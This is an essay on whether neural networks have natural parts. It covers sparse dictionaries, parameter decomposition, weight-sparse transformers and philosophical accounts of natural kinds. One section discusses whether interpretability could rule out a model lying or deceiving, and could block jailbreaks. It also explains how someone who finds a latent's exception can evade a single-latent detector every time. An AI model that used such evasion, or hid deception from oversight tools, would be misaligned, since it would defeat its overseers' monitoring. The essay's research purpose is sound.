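The 2.7% is much less informative than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match can't have two. Between VPD runs that differ only in their seed, the average best cosine for write directions is 0.48, which is below the threshold. Many subcomponents in the smaller run therefore probably have no match in the larger one, which would keep the figure low whether or not any had split. The researchers say the pattern holds for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which weakens this objection, since more subcomponents should have a match at 0.3. A better measure would be the share with several matches among subcomponents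 that have at least one. Without that measurement, the stable number of subcomponents is better evidence against splitting.

### Different subcomponents from different seeds

The table gives the average best cosine between runs with different seeds.

| Parts compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
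| Groups of VPD subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Untrained VPD read or write directions | 0.13 |

VPD's agreement is well above that of untrained subcomponents but far below that of ordinary transcoders. The score for whole subcomponents exaggerates the gap with transcoders, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their read directions multiplied by the cosine between their write directions. A pair that scored 0.9 on both would score only 0.81 as a whole.

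Much of the difference comes from the training goal. VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, and transcoders trained for the same goal agree slightly less than VPD does. Ordinary transcoders are trained to reproduce every layer's activations, which adds constraints, many of which may have no effect on the model's predictions. Their higher agreement therefore doesn't show that their latents are closer to the network's own parts.

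Even so, different VPD runs produce quite different subcomponents from exactly the same weights. This could be because the directions within blocks are arbitrary. If that were the main reason, comparing whole blocks should give much better agreement, but grouping subcomponents that tend to be active together raised the agreement score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers had not carefully tuned this first attempt at grouping, so it may have missed the right blocks.

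The runs with different capacities reached about the same sparsity and accuracy, but their subcomponents had little similarity across runs. We would expect this if many decompositions were about equally good, though all the runs could also have missed a better one.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set of subcomponents. They suggest there may be a space of optimal decompositions, all faithful to how the network works, and note that networks may learn so easily partly because they have many good solutions. They consider agreement between seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness. If they are right, a better training method would make the subcomponents more accurate but not unique.

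### Networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose existing parts are easier to use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes OpenAI's method, which keeps only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

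This gives the axes of the residual stream a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer. In the earlier example, rotating the residual stream changed a neuron's output weights from (0.5, 0) to (0.3, 0.4). The network computed the same function, but with two nonzero weights instead of one. A limit on nonzero weights therefore rules out most rotations, and researchers can use the coordinates as parts without training a dictionary.

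The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed all activations outside it at their averages. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second neuron is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

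A second circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If this account is right, the model should fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. The full model and ordinary models of similar ability both failed on them. These failures are better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the account correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs and the ordinary models' failures suggest that they may use a similar method.

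The study also tested whether the circuits were necessary, which Méloux and colleagues did not require of theirs. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance. This rules out a complete backup elsewhere in the network, but a different circuit could still work if it shared some parts with the first. The search for circuits was only partly automatic, because the researchers removed some unnecessary parts by hand and in a few cases treated several redundant parts as one.

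Some neurons in these models are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. According to Barez and colleagues, keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult in late 2026.

The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model's activations. This made the existing model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

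But the researchers note that each bridge is itself a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's coordinates as its latents. Although the sparse model's parts are built in, their correspondence to the ordinary model is learned, so another training run could produce a different one.

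## Whether the parts are natural kinds

Dividing the weights instead of the activations still gave different parts in different training runs. How much this matters depends on what would make a division correct. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of whoever does the grouping. Gold is a standard example, while "things that weigh less than a kilogram" is not a natural kind.

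In interpretability, a latent groups the inputs that activate it, and a term such as "induction head" groups parts of different networks. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, so whether each of these groupings is a natural kind depends on the account used.

### Essences, clusters and patterns

According to the oldest account, the members of a natural kind share an essence, a property that explains their other shared properties. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* gives the example of oxygen, whose atomic structure explains its physical and chemical properties. Few latents would meet this standard. For example, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", although that word starts with S.

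Biological species fail the test too, because no internal property defines a species. For any given property, some members may lack it, and later generations may evolve without it. But species are central to biology, so many philosophers have looked for a looser definition of natural kinds.

*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) gives the most influential account of natural kinds, which treats them as homeostatic property clusters. These are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For example, members of a species share most of their anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. No single property is essential, and some cases are borderline. A sharp definition of a species would hide the fact that new species arise through intermediate populations.

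Boyd ties kinds to causes because science relies on induction. If we group samples arbitrarily, we can't use the properties of the samples we have seen to predict those of the next one. We can likewise ask whether the texts that have activated a latent let us predict which new texts will activate it. Tian and colleagues measured this by testing latents on newly written texts, and some latents with convincing descriptions did badly.

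Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe Boyd's natural kinds as products of both human interests in classification and the state of the world. Boyd contrasts "gene", whose definition should contain little convention, with "fish fork", whose definition is largely arbitrary. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, objects that being a property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. On Magnus's view, clusters explain how some natural kinds exist but do not define what a natural kind is.

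Boyd also discusses kinds that people bring about, such as social groups. Human classification can change what it classifies, but through ordinary causes and not by definition. Similarly, researchers chose a training method for weight-sparse transformers that made neurons correspond more closely to concepts, but whether a particular neuron corresponds to a concept is still a matter of fact.

Induction heads fit the cluster account well, because their attention pattern, their copying and a characteristic structure in their weights tend to occur together. Training on text full of repeated phrases is a plausible common cause of these properties. Many induction heads also perform other functions, so the kind has no sharp boundary.

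*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the most permissive of the accounts. It counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point. Dennett's example is an image of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except where random noise has changed them. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Listing only the exceptions takes about 420 bits if 10% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are, plus a few bits to state the rule. If 50% are wrong, this method saves nothing, so on this account there is no pattern.

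By this standard, both dictionaries for three colours and three shapes can describe real patterns. If all nine combinations are equally common, identifying one takes 3.17 bits, whether we name the combination or name the colour and shape separately. The six-latent dictionary then gives a shorter total description because it has three fewer directions to list.

A dictionary with a direction for each combination can give the shorter description if some combinations are more common. Suppose half the inputs are blue squares and the other eight combinations are equally common. Naming the combination then takes 2.5 bits on average, while naming colour and shape independently takes 2.66. In 768 dimensions, with 16 bits per number, the three extra directions take up 36,864 bits, which the shorter codes make up for after about 230,000 inputs. A code for shape that took colour into account would remove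 this advantage. Unlike the sparsity penalty, compression therefore doesn't automatically favour combinations.

Dennett's standard counts a great many patterns as real. McAllister points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns and asks how we can tell which are evidence of a phenomenon. The same question applies to the giraffe latent in the hypothetical drawing network, because the latent compresses the activations even though the network has no separate unit for giraffes.

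### Parts relative to a question

In Robert Cummins's account of functional analysis (1975), a part's function is what it contributes to the ability of the whole system that we want to explain. The heart is a pump when we explain how oxygen reaches the muscles, but the closing of its valves is what matters when we explain the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. On this view, the question of what a network's parts are is incomplete unless we specify what they should explain.

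Carl Craver (2009) made a related point about Boyd's clusters. If a mechanism holds a kind together, we need to know where that mechanism ends and when two mechanisms count as the same. Craver argued that the answers depend partly on what researchers want to explain. For example, the heads that share a query subcomponent in Bushnaq and colleagues' model may count as one mechanism or several, depending on whether we want to explain where they attend or what they copy.

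| Account | What makes a division correct | If two good dictionaries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared essence | One underlying property explains the rest | At least one has probably missed the kinds |
| Property clusters | A mechanism keeps the properties together | Both may be right, especially about borderline cases |
| Real patterns | It shortens the description of the data | Both may describe real patterns |
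| Functional analysis | It explains the chosen ability | They may suit different questions |

### The argument from disagreement

The experiments on seeds and dictionary sizes suggest an argument against natural parts:

1. If a network had natural parts, sound methods would converge on them.
2. The methods do not converge.
3. So the network has no natural parts, or these methods do not find them.

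Biology gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Some biologists define species by interbreeding, others by ancestry or ecological role, and these definitions can give different boundaries. But few biologists conclude that the difference between a robin and a sparrow is a matter of convention. On Boyd's account, we should expect some disagreement about natural kinds.

But the comparison with species doesn't fit the experiments on random seeds very well. Those experiments apply the same definition twice and get different parts, as if two biologists used the same interbreeding test on the same birds and came back with different lists of species. Species definitions also agree about most familiar animals, and evolution explains many of the disputed cases. About a third of the latents in a Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of eight other runs, and nobody has shown that these are borderline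 cases of features the other runs found.

Imperfect optimisation is a better objection to the premise that sound methods would agree if natural parts existed. On artificial data with known features, separate SAEs can miss the true dictionary in different ways, so they can disagree even when there is a correct answer. We could keep the premise by calling a method sound only if it always finds the best solution. But nobody knows whether today's SAEs meet that standard, so their disagreement would no longer be evidence about whether natural parts exist.

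The premise also fails when two methods describe the same thing in different coordinates. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the disagreement. In his example, two interpreters each predict a person's behaviour well but treat different actions as noise. They sometimes make opposite predictions, and each is sometimes right. Dennett held that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact favours either one.

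Two dictionaries are like the two temperature scales if their latents span the same plane and a fixed formula converts one set of strengths into the other. They are more like Dennett's interpreters if they leave errors on different inputs and no such formula exists. Researchers could test for a formula by trying to calculate the strengths in each dictionary from those in the other.

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with factor analysis, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. Different rotations of the factors can fit the scores equally well. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that investigators tend to name their factors and then treat them as real things beyond the test scores. Everitt still thought such variables could be extremely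 helpful. Researchers who name latents run the same risk, because a name such as "strategic deception" suggests more than a pattern of activity.

The second premise is too sweeping. In the 96 runs on GPT-2, about half the latents recurred almost every time and a tenth almost never did. The argument doesn't apply to the first group. It counts against the individual latents in the second group, but not against the subspace they occupy, which also recurred.

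Disagreement between different methods is harder to interpret than disagreement between seeds. SAEs divide activations while parameter decomposition divides weights, so there is no reason for their parts to match one to one. The argument from disagreement is therefore strongest against particular latents, such as one that appears in a single run, corresponds to no stable subspace and has no causal effect.

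### Whether agreement shows that a part is real

People in many cultures have picked out both the Pleiades and Orion in the night sky. The stars of the Pleiades formed together and travel together. In Orion, Bellatrix is about 250 light years away and Rigel more than 800, so the figure they form depends on where we view it from. Agreement between observers doesn't show whether the stars in a group are physically related, because all the observers are looking from Earth.

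How much agreement should count depends on how likely it would be without a natural part:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(agreement | natural part) / P(agreement | no natural part)

Suppose a natural part would recur in 90% of runs and one produced by the method would recur in 10%. Finding a match then multiplies the odds that the part is natural by nine, and failing to find one divides them by nine. If a part produced by the method would instead recur in 80% of runs, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and a failure halves them. Sharing a seed, text or a sparsity penalty makes runs more likely to agree for reasons unrelated to the network's own parts, which weakens both agreement and disagreement as evidence.

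A common origin can be part of what makes a kind natural. *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) treats a species held together by reproduction and a common gene pool as a historical kind. Networks trained on the same text may resemble one another for a similar reason. Their common features can be natural kinds even if a network trained on different text would lack them, though the common origin limits how far we can generalise.

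### Features as fundamental units

Olah and colleagues made the best-known case for natural parts in *Zoom In*. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, as cells are of living things, and speculated that similar features form in different networks. Their best example is curve detectors, which they found in several image-recognition networks. Across these networks, the neurons respond to similar images, build on similar earlier detectors and contribute to similar later ones. A plausible common cause is that images contain many curves and detecting them helps to recognise objects. "Curve detector" is therefore a good candidate for a natural kind by Boyd's standard.

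A network may have curve detectors without having a definite number of them, because orientation varies continuously and a single block of directions can represent every orientation as a closed loop. Similarly, geology explains why mountains exist, but not whether a ridge with two summits is one mountain or two.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. The definition would make agreement between networks part of what a feature is, and it does not depend on what people find meaningful. But it would exclude a property that only one network learned, even if that network relied on it.

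The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's computation consists entirely of operations on feature directions, and that each direction stands for a concept a person can understand by itself. This goes further than the claim that some features have directions, since it implies that a long enough list of features would describe everything the network does. The best support for the hypothesis is that SAEs have found directions for a very wide range of concepts, and many of these directions change the output as their descriptions suggest. This support is limited, because finding many such directions doesn't show that the network contains nothing else.

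There are several reasons to doubt that the parts are natural kinds. Even with a seemingly simple concept like "dog", it is unclear whether "greyhound" is another simple concept or a compound of "dog" and something else. Some variables may also have no counterpart in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could explain that counter by listing the texts on which its value is high.

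A part's role can depend on its context. In a particular circuit, a latent may track whether a noun is plural, even though the texts that activate it most strongly suggest a narrower role. A description based only on those texts would miss what the latent does in that circuit.

The most basic doubt is whether a network must represent all of its knowledge. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions gave it a higher score. The program represents the positions and the scores, but it may have no single variable for the reason the move is better. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. If much of a network's knowledge is like this, a complete list of features would still leave out how the network uses them. These doubts are reasons to think the list of features is incomplete, but they do not show that the features already found are unreal.

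### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a more realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it gives the right activations at each layer, not just the right output.

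Their defence adapts the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's successful new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. They use the argument twice. First, networks make good predictions on new data, so the networks' representations probably correspond to something in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations behave as representations under intervention, the explanation probably approximates the ur-explanation.

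The argument gives good reason to think there is something to discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is harder to justify. Different dictionaries can give exactly the same activations. Success at predicting those activations supports all of these dictionaries equally, so it is evidence only for what they have in common.

A record of every arithmetic step the network performs on an input does provide a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and agree that it is usually too long to be useful. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and people can disagree about what to omit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this, writing that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, and that SAE users already assume features to be sparse and linear. The same computation may therefore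 have several good summaries, and realism about the computation would not settle which summary's features are the network's own.

They also use three conditions for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. These conditions are much stricter than a good description score, but they only test whether a pattern represents something, not whether it is a basic unit. The giraffe latent would pass all three. It is active on requests for giraffes, removing it would spoil the drawing, and inserting it into a request for an elephant would make the result more like a giraffe.

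### Several decompositions at once

Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition in favor of a view called explanatory pluralism. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is more real or more mechanistic than the others. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goal. Williams and colleagues therefore want to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

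It accounts well for dictionaries of different sizes. Someone who wants to know whether a model recognises mathematics may need one broad latent, while someone studying its mistakes in topology may need many narrow ones, and both descriptions can be correct.

Pluralism does much less to explain why SAEs that differ only in their seed learn different latents. These SAEs have the same size, the same training goal and usually the same user, so a difference in interests can't explain this. Cells and organs also fit together, because an organ consists of cells, but nobody has shown a comparable relation between unmatched latents from two runs.

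Pluralism also doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. The fifty variables let us predict how the drawing network would draw a unicorn, but a list of known animals does not. Once people have chosen a question, which answers work depends on the network. Pluralism is close to Boyd's view in this respect, and the two differ mostly over whether to call the successful groupings natural.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The content is the property represented, such as the day of the week, and the vehicle is whatever inside the network represents it. Two dictionaries can agree about the content but disagree about the vehicle. For example, if several SAEs had different latents around the weekday circle, we could read off the day from any of them. Comparing their directions would still count this as disagreement.

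### What survives a change of basis

Another response is to accept as real only what does not depend on the choice of description. Wallace (2024) takes a related view of physics, where the same system can consist of particles in one theory and a continuous medium in another. Wallace argues that real patterns explain only part of how such accounts fit together, and that the rest of the explanation is that the mathematical structure is more basic than the list of objects.

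For a network, the corresponding view would be that only what stays the same under a change of basis is real. Single coordinates of the residual stream would then not be parts of the network, because the choice of axes is arbitrary. The OV matrix of an attention head is a better candidate, because it stays the same however we rotate the value vectors inside the head.

This rule is a useful filter, but we can't use it to choose between dictionaries. When we rotate the residual stream, each latent's direction and the weights that read it rotate too, so every dot product stays the same. Two rival dictionaries therefore both survive the change.

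A stricter rule would keep only what all equally good dictionaries share. That would include the latents that recur in almost every run and the subspace that the other latents occupy. But the result depends on how we define "equally good". If we judge dictionaries by reconstruction alone, many will tie, and they may share little. If we also require their latents to have separate causal effects, some dictionaries may fail, and the rest may all share directions that had looked arbitrary.

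Something that stays the same when the description changes isn't necessarily a part, either. Rotating an activation vector never changes its length, for example, but that length combines the contributions of all the features present.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers can be certain of translating between their different concepts. The paper's "latents" are hidden variables in a probabilistic model, not elements of a dictionary. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, A and B. Alice can be sure that B determines A, whatever B is, if two conditions hold.

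The first is mediation. Once we know the hidden variable, neither observation tells us anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A)

Bob's variable has to satisfy this condition too. The second condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice's variable. Each observation alone must be enough to determine it:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Translation works because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through B. We can read A from either observation, so A is part of what they have in common, and B must contain it.

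Alice's hidden variable A must satisfy redundancy to guarantee that Bob's hidden variable B determines it. Bob can use X₁ itself as B, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, and B then determines A only if X₁ does. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine A as well.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in a distant one. Two physicists who fully explain the link between the regions must therefore both have something from which they could calculate the temperature.

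Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose a switch is on half the time, and two sensors each report its state wrongly 10% of the time. Alice uses the first sensor's report as the hidden variable, and Bob uses the second's. Both choices satisfy mediation, and Alice and Bob make identical predictions. But the reports differ 18% of the time, so neither determines the other. If we replace each sensor with a group of 25 independent ones, the majority in a group is wrong less than one time in a million. Either group then reveals the switch's state almost perfectly, and that state is an approximate natural latent.

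The theorem allows for such approximations. If the mediation error is at most ε₁ bits and the redundancy error is at most ε₂ bits, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

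This gives realism about features a clearer basis than agreement alone does. Either half of a long French text is enough to identify the language, so any set of variables that fully explains the statistical connection between the halves must also determine the language, no matter who chose the variables. This holds even if the language isn't a natural latent by itself, which it probably isn't, since the halves also share a topic and an author.

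The theorem may not cover SAEs, because training doesn't require an SAE's latents to explain the connection between two parts of a text. It also guarantees only that one set of variables determines another, perhaps through a complicated formula. French need not have its own direction, and a latent in one dictionary need not have a single counterpart in the next. The latents of two dictionaries could determine each other exactly and still match poorly by cosine similarity.

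Redundancy can't be the only reason latents recur, either. A latent for words beginning with "Tro" usually has no guarantee of this kind, because a single word carries the information. The latent for "no longer" usually lacks one for the same reason, yet it reappears in nearly every run.

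## Claims that depend on one right set of parts

One dictionary for a network can contain a latent for deception while another dictionary for the same network does not. This matters much more to a researcher who wants to show that a behaviour never occurs, or to count the network's parts, than to one who wants a single direction that detects or changes a particular behaviour. If such a direction works, it does so whether or not another method also finds it.

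| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This direction detects requests for malware | One direction that works on new text |
| Changing this direction makes the model more honest | One direction with the right effect |
| Nothing in the model makes it lie | A complete list of parts, with the role of each understood |
| The model contains a certain number of subsystems | Facts about where each one ends |

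Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches that differ in whether they require dividing the whole network into parts. In reverse engineering, researchers divide the network first and then study what each part does, so anything arbitrary in the division affects the result. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for something in the network that corresponds to it, without having to list everything else there.

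### Listing every feature to rule out a behaviour

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, set out the most demanding aim, which is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing can't establish such a claim, because ordinary tests measure average performance on a tiny sample of the possible inputs. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens. Olah suggested that researchers with a complete set of features could go through the features instead of the inputs, and so cover everything the model does, but called this idea vague and highly speculative.

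The suggestion goes back to "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), which notes that finding no deception feature would be the wrong goal, because a model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a spy novel. The useful claim would be about how the model uses that feature, for example that the feature plays no part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its user.

Some recent hopes are nearly as broad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that developers can find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden answers, only by trial and error. He wrote that if they could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. This hope for future methods also depends on completeness, because it covers all jailbreaks.

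Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority after finding that linear probes did better on practical tasks, according to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned online reference work. Barez and colleagues still recommend aiming for complete mechanistic understanding if the long-term goal is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. They add that the results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not transfer to the most capable models.

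Strictly, a guarantee of this kind requires a complete list of parts, not a unique one. If two lists each accounted for everything the network does, checking either would be enough. But when researchers check latents one at a time, the result also depends on how the dictionary divides the network into parts. Suppose one dictionary has latents for persuasion and for false statements, and a larger one adds a latent labelled "deception" for texts that contain both, as in the "blue square" example. "No latent stands for deception" is then true of the first dictionary and false of the second, though the network is the same. To avoid missing deception in the first dictionary, researchers would have to check combinations of latents, and the 34 million latents of Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet form almost 600 trillion pairs.

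Existing dictionaries are also far from complete. That SAE had no latents for many London boroughs, and according to Longterm Wiki, Amodei estimated that even small models may have a billion or more features. An SAE's reconstruction error could contain anything its latents don't capture.

The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that even a longer list of features would not guarantee that nothing worrying remains in a model. A single latent can prove that the model represents something worrying, but ruling out everything worrying requires assuming that none of its knowledge or goals are tacit, in Dennett's sense. Many animals behave as if their goal were to spread their genes, but they do so through separate behaviours and may not represent that goal anywhere. A model could mislead people in a similar way, and a list of its features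 would then have no entry for the overall pattern.

### One direction that does its job

Steering a model doesn't require one right set of parts, because a direction can be useful even if another would work as well. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical model that drops its advice to go to hospital when the patient objects. To steer such a model, researchers write pairs of texts that do and don't show the behaviour they want, calculate the average difference between the activations, and add that difference to the residual stream as the model generates text. Steering directions often work less well on related tasks, so researchers need to test them on new cases, but they don't need to compare them with rival decompositions.

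A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. PISCES, a method for removing a model's knowledge of a concept, finds SAE latents associated with the concept and uses them to edit the MLP weights that write it. Barez and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy on the target concept to near chance while preserving the model's general abilities. An SAE trained with another seed might learn different latents, but this edit would still have worked.

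Absorption can make a detector fail even when the detector needs only one latent. Suppose a latent is active on requests for help with weapons, except for requests about one type of weapon, where a more specific latent is active instead. If that type makes up 1% of the test requests, a detector that uses the general latent can catch 99% of them and still miss every request about that type. Anyone who finds the exception can then evade the detector every time.

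The fault is in the rule for when the latent is active, and the latent's direction may still be correct. In the earlier example, the encoder of the absorbing "starts with S" latent gives "short" a score of 0, but the dot product of the activation with the latent's direction is 1. A detector that used this dot product would therefore catch "short", which the latent misses. This could be one reason linear probes do better in practice, although overlapping directions in a real model would add false readings. Absorption also affects deletion, because setting the general latent to zero changes nothing on an input where it is already zero.

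### Explaining a mind by simpler parts

Philosophers of mind have a related question about parts. If we explain how a person ties their shoes by imagining a little man in the head who follows a rulebook, we still have to explain how the little man follows it. Homuncular functionalism, which Daniel Dennett and William Lycan defended, permits such little men, or homunculi, as long as they become less clever at each step. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, lists its three conditions:

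- the parts have different abilities from the one we want to explain;
- those abilities are simpler;
- the analysis continues until the parts need no intelligence at all.

The circuit for "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 gives the kind of explanation that homuncular functionalism describes. It divides the task of completing the sentence into noticing a repeated name, ignoring it and copying the other one, and each of these steps breaks down into dot products and weighted sums. By contrast, an Arabic feature would be a homunculus that does the whole job of recognising Arabic. In the essay, the Google DeepMind researcher questions how far "with an Arabic feature" explains how a network recognises Arabic, since we still need to know how the network computes that feature.

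The three conditions don't require a division to be the only one that meets them. If the aim is to show that intelligence can arise from unintelligent parts, one working division is enough. This is an inference from the conditions, but Dennett's own change of mind supports it. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes an account from 1978 in which the simplest homunculi only add and subtract, so a machine could replace them. In 2008 Dennett still thought this strategy was basically right, but he had changed his view of the parts. He no longer pictured them as a cooperative committee. Neurons now seemed to him to compete for energy and raw materials, and he thought the earlier analysis had stopped at least one step too early.

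Explaining how a particular mind works is more demanding, because the parts must be ones it actually uses. Nobody disputes that the bottom level of a transformer is arithmetic. People disagree about whether to divide the levels above into neurons, heads, latents or subcomponents, and several divisions of those levels could meet all three conditions.

Figdor argues that the first two conditions are unnecessary. Planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms do, and that explanation isn't circular. Similarly, a mathematical model of learning based on animal data was later useful for simulating the activity of neurons, and researchers use it to describe both animals and neurons as predicting. For Figdor, such a description is informative if we already have some idea of what the ability is, and have equations that help determine when something has it. If Figdor is right, homuncular explanation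 restricts how to divide a mind even less, since parts may share the abilities of the whole.

### Whether a part could have experiences

Explaining a mind by its parts doesn't imply that the parts have minds. Dennett denies that neurons are conscious in any rich sense and compares them to yeast cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that something is a mental state of a particular type because of its role in a system, not because of what it is made of. On this view, a part more complex than a neuron might have experiences if its own states had the right roles.

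In *what are suffering subroutines*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers whether parts of a mind could suffer. A subroutine is a section of a program that performs one task, and Tomasik extends the term to any part of a system that processes inputs to produce outputs. The fact that we don't notice suffering in parts of our own brains doesn't show that there is none. If the people of China used telephones to simulate a conscious brain, that brain would have no access to their thoughts and could be happy while they were miserable. Tomasik is undecided about whether simple subroutines matter, and how much.

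If subroutines did matter morally, we would want to know how many there are. Tomasik points out that almost any grouping could qualify, since every region of the universe receives inputs from the rest and affects it in return. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different groups. Boundaries in the program code don't help much, because a compiler, which translates code for the machine, may copy a subroutine's instructions into the code that uses it. Tomasik's earlier *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises the question of how to count minds that contain smaller minds and leaves the answer to later generations.

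The boundaries also affect what a subsystem seems to want. In one of Tomasik's examples, a unit in a network sabotages its rivals so that its preferred action wins. The rivals are victims if we treat them as separate, but if we treat all the units as one system, we could say that the system wanted the sabotage.

To avoid choosing a single interpretation, Tomasik proposes weighing all of them:

value(*P*) = Σᵢ value(*C*ᵢ) × plausibility(*P*, *C*ᵢ)

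Here *P* is a physical process, each *C*ᵢ is a concept that might apply to it, such as "frustrated goal", and the plausibilities add up to 1. Suppose seriously frustrating an agent's goals has a value of −100, and the plausibility that a video-game enemy has goals is 0.001. Killing the enemy then contributes −0.1.

The formula helps when people disagree about what a process is, but not when they disagree about how many processes there are. If we counted a thousand overlapping versions of the same enemy separately, the total would be −100 again. This objection is an inference from the formula, but Tomasik says he has no good solution to the multiplication of agents.

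Tomasik doesn't discuss dictionaries, but they make the difficulty clear. The number of subjects of experience in a system has to depend on the system itself. If every latent were a possible subject, training an SAE with twice as many latents could nearly double that number without changing the network.

### Selection and integration as boundaries

A part's history might determine its boundaries. Lycan's version of functionalism is teleological, meaning that it defines a part by what it is for. *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles*, a blog post about a conversation with Lycan, reports that he was still happy with this view, which he first defended in a 1987 book. On one common account, a part is for whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. A kidney and an arbitrary lump of tissue both have inputs and outputs, but only the kidney has a history of being selected for what it does.

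Using that history to count subjects of experience is a further step, and it is hard to do for a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce one loss, so it doesn't clearly select heads or subspaces as units. A latent has a history of selection, but the SAE's training selected it for reconstructing activations, not for any function in the network. The reply also implies that two networks with identical weights could have different parts if training produced one and chance produced the other.

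The strength of the connections between parts is another candidate. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, counts a set of elements as a subject only if it is more integrated than any other set that overlaps it. A much simpler measure than Tononi's shows how this rule could give a definite number of subjects. On this measure, a group's integration is the smallest total strength of the connections we would have to cut to split the group in two.

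| Connections among four units | Integration of a linked pair | Integration of all four | Number of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D have strength 10; B–C has strength 1 | 10 for A–B and C–D | 1 | Two |
| Every pair has strength 5 | 5 | 15 | One |

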